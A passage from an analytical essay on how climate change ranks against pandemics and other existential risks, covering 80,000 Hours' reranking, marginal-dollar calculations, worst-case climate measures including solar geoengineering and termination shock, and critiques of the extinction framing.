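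The method compares what the next dollar or worker would achieve on each problem. A problem can be enormous and deserve far more money than it gets, yet still rank below one where the next dollar would achieve more.

### Why 80,000 Hours moved climate change down

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its group of most pressing problems and into "other pressing problems", alongside global health. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* gives four main reasons:

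- Climate change is much less neglected than the other problems it focuses on, and it expects this to continue.
- Progress so far has made the most extreme outcomes less likely.
- Recent projections make warming of more than 4 °C less likely than people used to think.
- Warming is much less likely to cause human extinction than artificial intelligence, pandemics or nuclear war.

To show that climate change is not neglected, it cited an estimate that the world spends $1.265 trillion a year on it, nearly double the $640 billion it had cited in 2022. This was about 10 times spending on biosecurity and more than 3,000 times spending on factory farming. It argued that in a field this crowded, the 100,000th person to join will probably achieve less than the 100th did.

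80,000 Hours accepted that climate change may be more tractable than its top problems. Anyone can check progress by measuring emissions, and some policies have clearly worked. German subsidies, for example, helped cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020. 80,000 Hours still judged that this advantage didn't make up for the differences in scale and neglectedness.

It also argued that people worried about warming leading to war could work on preventing war directly, for instance by making an accidental nuclear launch less likely. Peace would make it easier for countries to cut emissions together, so work on either problem indirectly helps with the other.

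80,000 Hours wants climate change to get more money than it does now, but thinks many people, especially those starting their careers, could do even more good by working on other problems.

As of 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' website lists climate change last of seven "core problems". Its inclusion could look like a promotion, but 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organisation had merged its separate categories into one ranking. Climate change was also last, ninth of nine, when Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the list in January.

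The position also rests on research that is becoming outdated. 80,000 Hours has concentrated on AI since April 2025, and it warns that its views on unrelated problems are unlikely to stay current. Climate spending has changed. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports just over $2 trillion in 2024 and estimates about $2.06 trillion for 2025.

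### The next dollar

Ord's estimates of 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics allow a rough comparison. Suppose the world spends $1.3 trillion a year on climate and $130 billion on biosecurity, and that each 1% rise in spending on either problem removes 0.1% of its risk. An extra $1.3 billion for biosecurity would raise spending by 1% and lower the risk from engineered pandemics by 1 in 30,000. The same amount for climate would raise spending by 0.1% and lower the risk from climate change by 1 in 10 million.

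The next dollar spent on pandemics therefore reduces existential risk about 333 times as much as the next dollar spent on climate change. A factor of 33 comes from the larger risk and a factor of 10 from the lower spending. The 0.1% is invented, but it doesn't affect the comparison as long as it is the same for both problems. If climate change were ten times as tractable as pandemics, the ratio would fall to 33.

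The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of the next dollar on pandemics, relative to climate |
|---|---|
| As above | 333 |
| Climate spending is $2.06 trillion | About 530 |
| Only spending on worst-case pandemics ($10 billion) and on cutting emissions ($1.9 trillion) counts | About 6,400 |
| Only spending aimed at the worst cases counts: $10 billion for pandemics, $1 billion for climate (invented) | 3 |
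| Warming is responsible for 5% of all other existential risk | 36 |
| Only people now alive count, and warming also causes 83 million ordinary deaths | 29 |
| A dollar removes the same share of either risk, however much others spend | 33 |
| A dollar removes a larger share in proportion to what others spend | 3 |
| Engineered pandemics carry a risk of 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 |

The ratio depends heavily on which spending is counted. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts spending on all work on disease outbreaks at $130 billion. 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, puts spending against worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion. Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion. Ord's 1 in 30 estimate covers only engineered pandemics, so the smaller figures match it better, and they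 make the ratio much larger.

Cutting emissions almost always makes extreme warming less likely, so it is reasonable to count all $1.9 trillion of that spending as reducing the risk. But a climate funder could, like the pandemic funder, count only money aimed at the worst cases, such as emergency food reserves. If that came to $1 billion a year, the ratio would fall to 3, assuming such work could address the whole 1 in 1,000 risk. A funder who counts only this spending, however, must also count only the part of the risk it could address. If that were a tenth, the ratio would be 33 again.

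Treating warming as a risk factor raises its priority but isn't enough by itself to reverse the ranking. With ten times the spending that pandemics receive, warming would have to account for 33 percentage points of existential risk to match them in risk per dollar, but Ord's total for all dangers is only about 17.

Comparing ordinary harms with existential risks requires a common unit, such as deaths. If every existential catastrophe killed all 8 billion people now alive, Ord's figures would mean an expected 8 million deaths from climate change and 267 million from engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours cites a projection by R. Daniel Bressler of 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1 °C, which would raise the climate total to 91 million. Warming of 4.1 °C is now unlikely, and at 2.4 °C Bressler projects 9 million deaths. The climate total would then be 17 million, and the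 pandemic figure would be about 16 times as large. However, Bressler's projections cover only deaths from heat, not those from floods, failed harvests or unrest, and no death toll includes lost homes or income.

Returns could also rise with spending, as they probably have in clean technology. According to Abraham and colleagues, the cost of electricity from solar panels fell by around 90% between 2010 and 2024, and the cost of battery storage by 93%. Early buyers made panels cheaper for later ones. But to close the whole gap, a dollar would have to remove 33 times as large a share of the risk in the field with ten times the money. That seems unlikely for the average climate dollar today, because nearly 95% of the money for cutting emissions goes to energy, transport and buildings, where many technologies are mature. Industry received only $29 billion in 2024, and early support there might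 still have the effect that solar subsidies once had.

Only the last row of the table puts climate ahead. Its 1 in 50,000 estimate for pandemics is at the low end of what 80,000 Hours reports from the 2022 forecasting tournament, where different groups' median estimates of extinction from biological risks ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. Ord's 1 in 30 is above that whole range, partly because it covers more than extinction. Replacing the 1 in 50,000 with 1 in 100 gives a ratio of 100. If climate's risk is also lower than Ord's estimate, at the 1 in 10,000 that 80,000 Hours gives for indirect effects, pandemics are ahead by a factor of two even with the 1 in 50,000 estimate.

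Ord has since said that the risk from climate change is falling, because of progress on emissions and a better understanding of climate sensitivity. But a commenter on Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* pointed out that the IPCC now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it did in 2014. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this but doubts it changes the overall picture much.

### How the extinction argument backfires

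Many campaigners, including Extinction Rebellion, call climate change an existential threat to argue that it deserves more money and attention than ordinary political issues. This is a good reason to put it ahead of issues that nobody thinks could end humanity, such as road building. But if the risk of extinction should decide where money goes, climate change must also be compared with other extinction risks, and it ranks poorly in that comparison. 80,000 Hours thinks Extinction Rebellion is on the right track but that "the rebellion could be broadened" to more neglected dangers.

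Climate change compares better with pandemics when extinction is left out. The forum post *Cost-effective pandemic preparedness* calculates that preventing all pandemic deaths would have to cost no more than $8 billion a year to match the best global health charities, which save a life for about $5,000. This implies an average of 1.6 million pandemic deaths a year, or 128 million over 80 years. Bressler's range for deaths from warming is 9 million to 83 million. If climate change also receives ten times as much spending, the next dollar does 15 to 140 times as much good on pandemics, compared with 333 times when extinction is included.

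Climate change wouldn't top the list of global problems even without the focus on extinction. 80,000 Hours says its top problem might be global health if it gave up its concern with existential risk, future generations and animals, along with its expectations about AI. Climate change would then compete for priority with malaria, which also kills mainly poor people and which charities already know how to prevent cheaply.

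### Does the method undervalue climate change?

Some effective altruists think 80,000 Hours is too quick to prefer direct work on other dangers, because that work may sometimes be ineffective. For instance, whether countries control dangerous technologies could depend mostly on how well they get on with each other, and specialists in those technologies may have little influence over that. If warming badly damages relations between states, limiting it might help more than another technical project. This argument needs evidence that cutting emissions improves those relations more cheaply than diplomacy does, which nobody seems to have.

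Another complaint is that the method leaves out urgency. If two problems are equal in scale, tractability and spending, they get the same rank even if only one of them can wait. Carbon dioxide emitted this decade will warm the planet for centuries, whereas a government can stockpile masks in 2035 almost as well as in 2027 (if no pandemic comes first). Johannes Ackva, who makes climate grants, told 80,000 Hours that much of climate policy and technology could be "locked in" within 10 to 15 years. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason for young people to choose another field, since they will do their best work after the important decisions have been made. For donors who can spend money now, the same forecast is a reason to give to climate sooner.

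The most useful criticism from outside effective altruism concerns what the $2 trillion in climate finance consists of. India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, a submission to the UN climate body, objects to treating that total as a measure of what rich countries give poor ones. About 85% of the money never crosses a border. Grants and cheap finance from advanced economies to poorer ones came to $58.7 billion, less than 3% of the total. India also notes that the total counts money that funders have committed but may not yet have paid out.

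India's argument is about treaty obligations, but it also matters for neglectedness. Abraham and colleagues count $333 billion that households spent on things like electric cars and heat pumps. Hardly any of that money was available for pandemics, and much of it did nothing for farmers facing drought. Adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of warming, received $64 billion in 2024, half of the broad figure for biosecurity. All climate finance to the least developed countries came to $36 billion. Protecting poor people from warming is therefore a small part of a very large field.

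A comparison of philanthropic spending is closer to the original one. According to 80,000 Hours, donors give $6–10 billion a year to climate change and about $1 billion to pandemic prevention. A foundation that expects to work mostly alongside other foundations could use those figures, which would put the ratio between 200 and 333.

80,000 Hours expected in 2024 that climate change would remain well funded even after a political backlash. Total funding has kept growing so far, although growth slowed from 16% in 2023 to 6% in 2024 and an estimated 2.5% in 2025. The forecast has been less accurate for poor countries. International public climate finance fell by 6% in 2024, and by 24% for the least developed countries. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that total development aid fell by a further 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, though many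 donors have tried to protect the climate part of it.

Critics can also argue that spending should be compared with need. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the world must spend at least $6.2 trillion a year on climate by 2035, three times what it spends now. The shortfall of more than $4 trillion is over thirty times the biosecurity budget. But a large shortfall doesn't show that the next dollar will achieve much. If pandemic prevention needs fifty times its present funding, its unfunded projects could still be better than those for climate change.

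The ranking reflects the judgement of the people 80,000 Hours consults. The forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes the organisation as regularly surveying specialists and "generalist advisors who share our values". Consulting such people is reasonable, but their agreement is weak evidence for anyone with different values. The ranking also leaves out justice, including the fact that warming does most harm to people who did least to cause it.

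### What the ranking can decide

A foundation choosing its next grant is in the situation the method was designed for. It is too small to change total spending much, can move its money freely, and can leave other work to other funders. If it cares mainly about existential risk and accepts estimates like Ord's, it should look first at pandemics. A foundation that cares mainly about poor people alive today should instead compare climate adaptation with malaria nets.

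The ranking compares whole fields, but projects within a field differ enormously. *Cost-effective pandemic preparedness* predicts that the best pandemic projects would beat global health charities but that ongoing disease surveillance probably would not. An excellent climate grant could easily be better than a mediocre pandemic one. 80,000 Hours thinks the right job can multiply a person's impact by 100, which is more than most of the ratios in the table, so a gifted battery engineer with no interest in biology probably shouldn't retrain.

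Very large donors have to allow for their own effect on the field. If $1.5 billion a year goes to preventing engineered pandemics, a donor who adds another $1.5 billion halves the value of the next dollar.

The method is a bad way to set a total climate budget. Suppose a world government divided the $1.4 trillion in the first calculation to minimise existential risk, under the same assumption about returns. It would do best to split the money in proportion to the risks, so about 97% would go to pandemics and climate spending would fall from $1.3 trillion to about $41 billion. Nobody proposes this, and 80,000 Hours itself says its list would have to be completely different if everyone followed its advice.

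One reason the split is absurd is that the low estimate of climate risk partly depends on the spending the split would abolish. Extreme warming has become less likely because governments and companies invested in clean energy, and most forecasts assume they will continue. The low estimate is therefore not a reason to stop investing.

Climate budgets pay for electricity, cleaner air and protection from ordinary floods as well as a lower chance of catastrophe. A government that wants to spend more on pandemics doesn't have to take the money from climate policy. It can raise taxes, borrow or cut something less useful than either, and it should fund both if both are worth more than they cost. Comparing the risks can help a finance minister decide where to put an unallocated billion, but a minister who wants to halve the climate budget needs to know how much warming, and how much harm of every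 kind, the cut would cause.

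## Choosing climate measures with the worst cases in view

A government that keeps its climate budget still has to decide how to spend it. Some measures do most of their good in the likely case, like the clinics in the ministry's example, and others in the worst case, like the harvest programme. A useful test is whether a measure would still work in the futures where people would need it most, such as those where the climate proves very sensitive, governments drop their climate policies, or countries stop cooperating. For example, a carbon market shared by friendly countries could cut a lot of emissions in the likely case but none in a world of trade wars.

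### Clean technology that doesn't depend on politics

Johannes Ackva leads the climate work at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving and applies this test to its climate grants. Damage grows faster than temperature, so avoiding a tenth of a degree of warming prevents more damage in a hot world than in a mild one. But climate politics has probably failed in the hottest worlds, so a measure that needs political support achieves least there.

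Suppose there is an 80% chance that the world warms by 2.3 °C, the median in Hausfather's Medium-low scenario, and a 20% chance that governments abandon climate policy and it warms by 3.3 °C, as in High. These probabilities are invented. Stricter carbon rules would avoid 0.010 °C of warming, but only if governments keep their climate policies. Research that makes clean cement cheaper than ordinary cement would avoid 0.007 °C in either case. On average, the carbon rules avoid slightly more warming, 0.008 °C compared with 0.007 °C. But if damage grows with the cube of temperature, each hundredth of a degree does about twice as much damage at 3.3 °C as at 2.3 °C, so the research prevents about 6% more damage than the rules.

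Solar power has spread this way. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because households and firms wanted to avoid expensive grid electricity. But the spread of technology still depends partly on politics, and in a nationalist world like that of the High scenario, tariffs could keep panels out of the countries that need them. A funder worried about that has a reason to back several technologies, including ones that few others support.

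80,000 Hours recommends work on clean technology, policy advocacy and research into removing carbon dioxide from the air. Of these, carbon removal protects least against political failure, because it usually produces nothing customers want, so governments have to pay for it. Cheap clean power needs no such payment and also reduces air pollution, so it serves both aims well.

### Early warning of tipping points

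As a system approaches a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and each year's value looks more like the last. Scientists look for these signs in measurements of ice sheets, forests and ocean currents. In 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began an £81 million programme to build an early warning system for tipping points, concentrating on the Greenland ice sheet and the currents of the North Atlantic.

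The method can't yet give a date for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues showed in 2024 that its predictions range from 2050 to 8065, depending on the data and assumptions.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of being close to tipping, and an indicator raises the alarm in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 20% of cases where it isn't. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. That would justify cheap preparations, such as breeding crops for a colder Europe, but a government would struggle to defend rationing fuel on that basis.

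Early warning does little to reduce ordinary harms, and its value in the worst cases depends on how people respond. Emission cuts take decades to change the temperature much, so a warning is most useful for measures that work within a few years, such as building up food stocks or cutting methane, which stays in the air for only about a decade.

### The tail risk treaty

Kemp and colleagues briefly suggest linking such warnings to an international agreement, a "tail risk treaty". Countries would agree in advance to stronger commitments that would take effect when indicators pointed to possible abrupt change.

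Countries can more easily make a promise they may never have to carry out than an immediate cut, and they can agree on it before they know who would lose most. But the trigger would be a statistical signal that is probably a false alarm, and any government facing a large bill would dispute it. Experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg suggest that such uncertainty can undermine cooperation. They asked groups to contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Groups usually avoided the loss when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but almost always failed when the threshold was uncertain, even though everyone knew the loss would be severe.

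A treaty that takes effect only after a warning might also encourage countries to delay cuts they would otherwise have made, and triggering emergency powers has its own dangers. The idea looks most promising for commitments that work quickly and do little harm if the alarm is false, such as promises to share grain and continue exports. Nobody has drafted it in enough detail to estimate how much it would reduce the risk.

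### Food for years when harvests fail

At 2 °C of warming, the top maize exporters would lose 53 million tonnes in an average year. A reserve large enough to replace that loss would cost about $11 billion to fill, at an illustrative $200 a tonne, but it would be empty after one year and the shortfall would recur the next. Reserves protect people against a sudden failure, such as a record drought in several regions at once, but not against permanently lower yields.

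The world also has a large food reserve in the crops it feeds to animals, which contain about a third of all crop calories. Diverting them to people could cover a severe shortfall, but this won't happen through the market alone if rich people can pay more for meat than poor people can pay for bread.

Some researchers study foods that don't depend on normal harvests, such as seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Most of this work is meant for a nuclear winter, in which crops fail from cold and darkness, but some of it would also help in a hot world. Jehn, Engler and colleagues find in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* that research on food security has formed a distinct part of the catastrophic-risk literature only since 2015.

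Reserves do fairly well under both aims. They soften ordinary price rises, and they may stop a bad year from starting a cascade.

### Stronger institutions

Full granaries are of little use to importing countries if exporters ban food exports. In 2022 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to restrict exports of food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid. The agreement covers only a small part of world trade, but it shows that governments will sometimes promise in advance not to impose an export ban. Debt contracts can also include relief agreed in advance. After a hurricane in 2024, Grenada used a clause in its bonds to postpone repayments. This leaves money for rebuilding and so weakens the debt spiral in Dyke's account of derailment.

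The earlier calculation with five layers of risk suggests why such agreements could matter in the worst cases. If a breakdown in cooperation makes every layer more likely to fail, halving the chance of a breakdown from 2% to 1% also halves the chance that all five fail together, from about 1 in 4,900 to 1 in 9,800. Nobody knows what it would cost to reduce the breakdown risk by that much. Stronger institutions probably serve both aims, but the evidence for particular programmes is much weaker than the evidence for solar panels.

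### How solar geoengineering would work

The measures above slow warming or help people live through it. Stratospheric aerosol injection could instead lower the temperature within a few years, so it might be the only quick response if the climate proves far more sensitive than expected. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 km up, where it would form particles that reflect sunlight.

Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*, used four climate models to simulate a programme of sulphur dioxide injection that starts in 2035 and holds warming near 1.5 °C while emissions follow a middling path. All four models give about 0.1 °C of cooling for each million tonnes injected per year, but this figure may not be accurate, because they represent the particles in similar ways. The models disagree about how much extra warming would remain in the Arctic and how tropical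 rainfall would change. Injecting at 30° north and south avoids a fault in many older simulations, in which injection near the equator cooled the tropics too much and the poles too little.

Solar geoengineering has a low direct cost. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) assumes that a very large programme would need about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year, or roughly 0.01% of annual world output. Countries could use it to reduce peak warming while they cut emissions and removed carbon. *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk* puts the environmental existential risks of climate change at arguably around 1%, and argues that solar geoengineering could eliminate them and make war over extreme warming less likely.

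The particles would not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep acidifying. The effects on farming are uncertain. One study found higher global yields of maize, wheat and rice, and another found lower yields of groundnuts in India.

### What would happen if it stopped

The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft have to keep replacing them. If the flights stopped for good, the hidden warming would return. Parker and Irvine use the simple rule that about half of the eventual warming comes back within a decade. If the world can tolerate an extra 0.2 °C per decade, a programme that hides no more than 0.4 °C can stop at any time without a "termination shock".

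A programme large enough to hold warming at 1.5 °C would probably exceed that. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* reports a UN forecast that warming could peak between 2.2 °C and 3.6 °C this century, so the programme would have to mask 0.7–2.1 °C of warming.

| | Peak of 2.2 °C | Peak of 3.6 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Warming hidden | 0.7 °C | 2.1 °C |
| Sulphur dioxide needed each year | 7 million tonnes | 21 million tonnes |
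| Extra warming in the first decade after a stop | About 0.35 °C | About 1.05 °C |
| Time to phase out at 0.2 °C per decade | 35 years | 105 years |

Even under RCP8.5, the rate of warming peaked at about 0.5 °C per decade. Stopping a programme would therefore be most dangerous in the high-warming scenarios where people had the most reason to start it.

In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) argued that people might stop stratospheric aerosol injection, despite knowing the consequences, if a separate disaster such as a nuclear war or an extreme pandemic destroyed their ability to continue. The disaster would have to be more destructive than either world war, since both left some industrial countries intact. The survivors would then face warming of perhaps 2 °C per decade, based on simulations with high emissions. Farmers without fuel, fertiliser or forecasts might not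 know what to plant, because the right crop would change every few years. Baum and colleagues can't rule out that the two disasters together would cause human extinction.

If only unrecoverable outcomes count, their decision rule comes to this. Geoengineering is worthwhile if:

existential risk from warming that it removes > chance of a disaster that stops it × extra chance that survivors never recover

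Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a disaster. If geoengineering removes all of Ord's 1 in 1,000 risk from climate change, it is worthwhile only if a sudden stop would raise the chance of permanent ruin after the disaster by less than 5 percentage points. With Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for indirect effects, the limit is 0.05 points. So the smaller the existential risk from warming, the weaker the existential case for large-scale geoengineering. The rule leaves out ordinary harms, which a working programme might reduce a great deal. It also treats the chance of the disaster as fixed, so it omits the benefit if geoengineering prevented a war over failed harvests.

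Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, reach a similar view after reviewing a wider range of dangers. They find no known way for the particles themselves to cause a global catastrophe, though they can't exclude an ecological surprise. They think geoengineering would make the likely outcomes of climate change milder but the unlikely ones substantially worse. They worry most about latent risk, because any disaster large enough to ground the aircraft would also bring rapid warming. One example is a solar storm like that of 1859, which could damage electronics, satellites and power grids across the world at once.

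### How serious is the danger of a sudden stop?

Parker and Irvine think people have overrated the risk of termination shock. A month after the flights end, 92% of the particles remain, and half are still there after eight months. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* cites a study in which a one-year interruption loses only about 20% of the cooling, which returns soon after flights resume. To cause a termination shock, a terrorist attack would have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields and prevent repairs for months. If several countries kept spare aircraft, none of them could end the programme alone.

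These points largely resolve the worry about terrorism, earthquakes and ordinary political quarrels, but they are less reassuring about a global catastrophe. Tang and Kemp note that restarting flights might be cheap and obviously worthwhile, but that governments have failed at such tasks before. During the Covid-19 pandemic, another 3 billion vaccine doses would have brought benefits of $17.4 trillion for at most $120 billion, yet production still fell short.

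The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Tang and Kemp accept that only a global calamity could stop a large programme for several years, while Parker and Irvine see no reason to dismiss the threat. They still disagree about how likely such a calamity is during the decades when people would depend on the aircraft. Tang and Kemp cite one model's estimate of a 0.9% annual chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. At that rate, the chance of such a war during a phase-out would be 27% if the phase-out took 35 years and 61% if it took 105. At a tenth of that rate, the chances would still be 3% and 9%. The hidden warming would shrink as the phase-out went on, so a late war would do less additional damage than an early one.

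A small programme avoids most of this. Tang and Kemp consider its risks negligible if it is well coordinated, but they expect governments to turn to geoengineering in a crisis, when they would want a large programme. A programme that is safe to stop at any moment lowers the peak temperature by only 0.4 °C. That might keep the climate below a particular tipping point, but it would not be enough for a world heading for 4 °C.

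Cutting emissions and removing carbon reduce the warming that geoengineering has to mask. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) describes this masked warming as an ecological debt and a sudden stop to geoengineering as a default on it. In the paper's economic model, geoengineering with no risk of stopping lowers the price of carbon, which discourages research on carbon removal. Adding the risk of a sudden stop partly restores that research, because only removal can eliminate the masked warming.

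### Geoengineering research and policy in 2026

Writing on behalf of the research organisation Reflective, Gruener (2026) acknowledges in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that nobody yet knows whether the method could be used responsibly. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out three phases of work before any monitored cooling: studying existing evidence, small outdoor experiments, and tests of how particles spread around the world. Together they would cost $370 million to about $1.4 billion, and would take 10 to 22 years if done one after another.

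Commercial and strategic interests may lead companies and states to act sooner. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), states and companies are increasingly seeking a strategic edge while regulation lags behind. Evidence in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) suggests that a lone actor taking control of the global temperature is a less likely danger.

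ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) states that there is no agreement on who would control solar geoengineering. The agency spends £56.8 million on climate cooling research, including two studies of how negotiations might go. In both, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to outweigh climate concerns, and participants often overlooked the scientific experts. This is weak evidence about real negotiations, but it is a reason not to assume the careful coordination that a safe programme needs. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement wants governments to rule the technology out. A ban would remove the danger of a sudden stop, but also the one tool that could cool the planet quickly if climate sensitivity proved very high.

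Research is easier to defend than deployment under either aim. It could reveal a fatal flaw before a frightened government starts deployment, but it could also make politicians less willing to cut emissions.

### Adaptation for the poor

A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, also a very severe storm, killed about 3,400 there in 2007. Warnings, shelters and embankments explain much of the difference. Few climate measures have such clear evidence that they save poor people's lives, and these protections help whether or not the worst cases happen.

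Adaptation's effect on the worst cases is much less certain. A country that copes well with floods is less likely to collapse, borrow heavily or lose people to emigration, and so may be less likely to start a cascade. But a cyclone shelter does not help when four exporters lose their harvests, and the places that most need adaptation rarely have nuclear weapons. A funder who cares only about the worst cases might therefore cut this spending, and many people would die as a result. Cash payments that start automatically in a drought are a partial exception, because they prevent ordinary hunger and also reduce the urban unrest that Tigchelaar and colleagues fear when food prices jump.

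| Measure | Effect on ordinary harms | Effect on the worst cases | Good under both aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean technology that is cheap without subsidies | Large | Large | Yes |
| Food reserves and emergency foods | Moderate | Large in a sudden failure, small if yields fall for good | Yes |
| Stronger institutions, including limits on export bans | Moderate | Probably large, but unmeasured | Probably |
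| Drought payments to poor households | Large | Moderate | Yes |
| Other adaptation for the poor | Large | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Early warning of tipping points | Small | Depends on the response | No |
| Tail risk treaty | Small | Unknown | No |
| Small solar geoengineering programme | Probably moderate | Small | Uncertain |
| Large solar geoengineering programme | Probably large while it lasts | Could be better or much worse | No |

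The ratings are judgements and leave out cost. A measure that fails one test may still be worth buying for the other.

### Who has taken up the approach?

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the government to assess threats that could seriously harm human civilisation and to include them in national disaster planning. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that the Act lists "sudden and severe changes to the climate" beside nuclear war and asteroids, but that the criteria for the list are unclear. The wording fits a collapse of the Atlantic circulation better than a slow decline in harvests, which could do as much damage.

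The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment for the government in 2024, reviewing the evidence on six dangers: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It concluded that global catastrophic risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade because of human-made dangers. It also found that poor international coordination and interactions between dangers raise several of the risks at once, which supports spending on institutions. But the assessment covers only existing evidence, so it doesn't provide the missing probability of a climate-driven collapse.

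In 2023, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council published a briefing note on hazards that could become catastrophic or existential. The note built on their earlier work defining hazards for disaster planners. In it, they called for more study of extreme scenarios so that governments can prepare for cascading hazards. Such work may change which scenarios planners rehearse, but it does not commit any government to spending.

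Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries has made the boldest claims. In *Planetary Solvency*, written with scientists at the University of Exeter and published in January 2025, it proposed checking regularly whether the Earth can keep supporting society, much as regulators check whether an insurer can pay its claims. It warned that the world economy could lose 50% of its output between 2070 and 2090, and associated 3 °C of warming by 2050 with more than 4 billion deaths. A 2026 sequel, *Parasol Lost*, added that cuts in air pollution are removing particles that had been cooling the planet.

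These numbers come from a stress test, though newspapers reported them much like forecasts. Insurers use such tests to find out whether they could survive a disaster, without claiming that it is likely. The death tolls are steps on a severity scale, with thresholds at 10%, 25% and 50% of the population, and no model of hunger or war produced them. Warming of 3 °C by 2050 is also far outside current projections, and even the High scenario reaches it only in the 2080s. The 50% loss goes back to a 2023 report in which the actuaries assumed that extreme warming would ruin the economy and worked backwards, so the assumption largely determines the result. The actuaries' criticism of economic models that make 3 °C look cheap is sound, but a minister should not use their death tolls in an expected-value calculation.

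The physical science report in the IPCC's next assessment will have a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and unlikely, high-impact events. Kemp and colleagues wanted a special report on catastrophic climate change, but the only special report planned for this cycle is about cities. The chapter should improve estimates of how the Earth might change abruptly. Other parts of the assessment would have to work out how many people would then go hungry and whether their governments would keep functioning, and there is less research on those questions.

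## Checking what the extinction framing leaves out

Most critics of giving extinction special weight in climate policy worry about the people this framing leaves out or the policies it might excuse, while others think scientists and officials still understate the danger. A better estimate of the chance of extinction would not answer every objection.

### Deaths that barely count

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that for humankind as a whole, even the world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Émile Torres, who co-wrote a history of the field and later became one of longtermism's fiercest critics, argued in essays from 2021 that people who think this way will easily neglect climate change, because it could kill millions in poor countries without threatening the species. The philosopher Alice Crary adds that calculations about where a donor's money does most good overlook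 the political and economic arrangements that keep people poor and in danger.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp trace the neglect of lesser global catastrophes to Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Bostrom contrasted efficient philanthropy with "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and they think work on lesser catastrophes could plausibly count as one of these projects. Ord is more moderate and would spend something on such catastrophes because they could make an existential one more likely. But on that reasoning, preventing a famine matters only because of its effect on existential risk.

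The usual reply is that one can worry about the worst cases and ordinary harms together. An expected-value calculation can include both, as the ministry's did when it compared clinics with a harvest programme. The objection therefore succeeds against Bostrom's rule, which is based only on existential catastrophe, but not against everyone who gives the worst cases extra weight.

A calculation can include ordinary deaths without their affecting the result. If an analyst also counts 10^14 future lives, a guess about a tiny change in the chance of extinction can outweigh millions of deaths. A government can guard against this by reporting ordinary harms separately and reserving part of its budget for measures that those harms alone justify. This does not answer Crary, because it leaves the arrangements she criticises in place.

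### Existential for whom?

About 700,000 people live in the Maldives, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu, less than 0.01% of the world's population. If they all moved to safety before their islands became uninhabitable, no one would die, but four societies might have ended. Steel and colleagues discuss the philosopher Joachim Wündisch, who considers such losses wrongs in their own right. He argues that rich countries owe these peoples more than places for refugees and should help whole societies to relocate. Australia has agreed to admit up to 280 people a year from Tuvalu, which has about 10,000. At that rate, moving everyone would take more than 35 years, and they would move as individuals rather than as a society.

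In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on what states must do about climate change. Several governments had told the court that warming threatened their countries' existence. In the opinion, the judges call climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions". They did not estimate the risk of human extinction, though a campaigner could easily quote the phrase as a finding that humanity may die out. Earlier in the opinion, they call the threat "existential" after listing floods, ruined crops, disease and the loss of species, so they are using the word more broadly than Bostrom does.

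The court's legal conclusions don't depend on extinction. States must act with due diligence to prevent *significant* harm to the climate, which is a far lower threshold. A state that breaks this duty may owe compensation if the injured country can show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. The court also found that a country that loses its territory does not necessarily stop being a state, and that it need not redraw its maritime boundaries as the coast retreats. A government could keep its United Nations seat and its fishing grounds even after its land was gone. That would protect some income and legal rights, but not the life people had there. The opinion is not legally binding, as the news report *Climate justice* (2025) notes, but it gives countries arguments to use in later cases.

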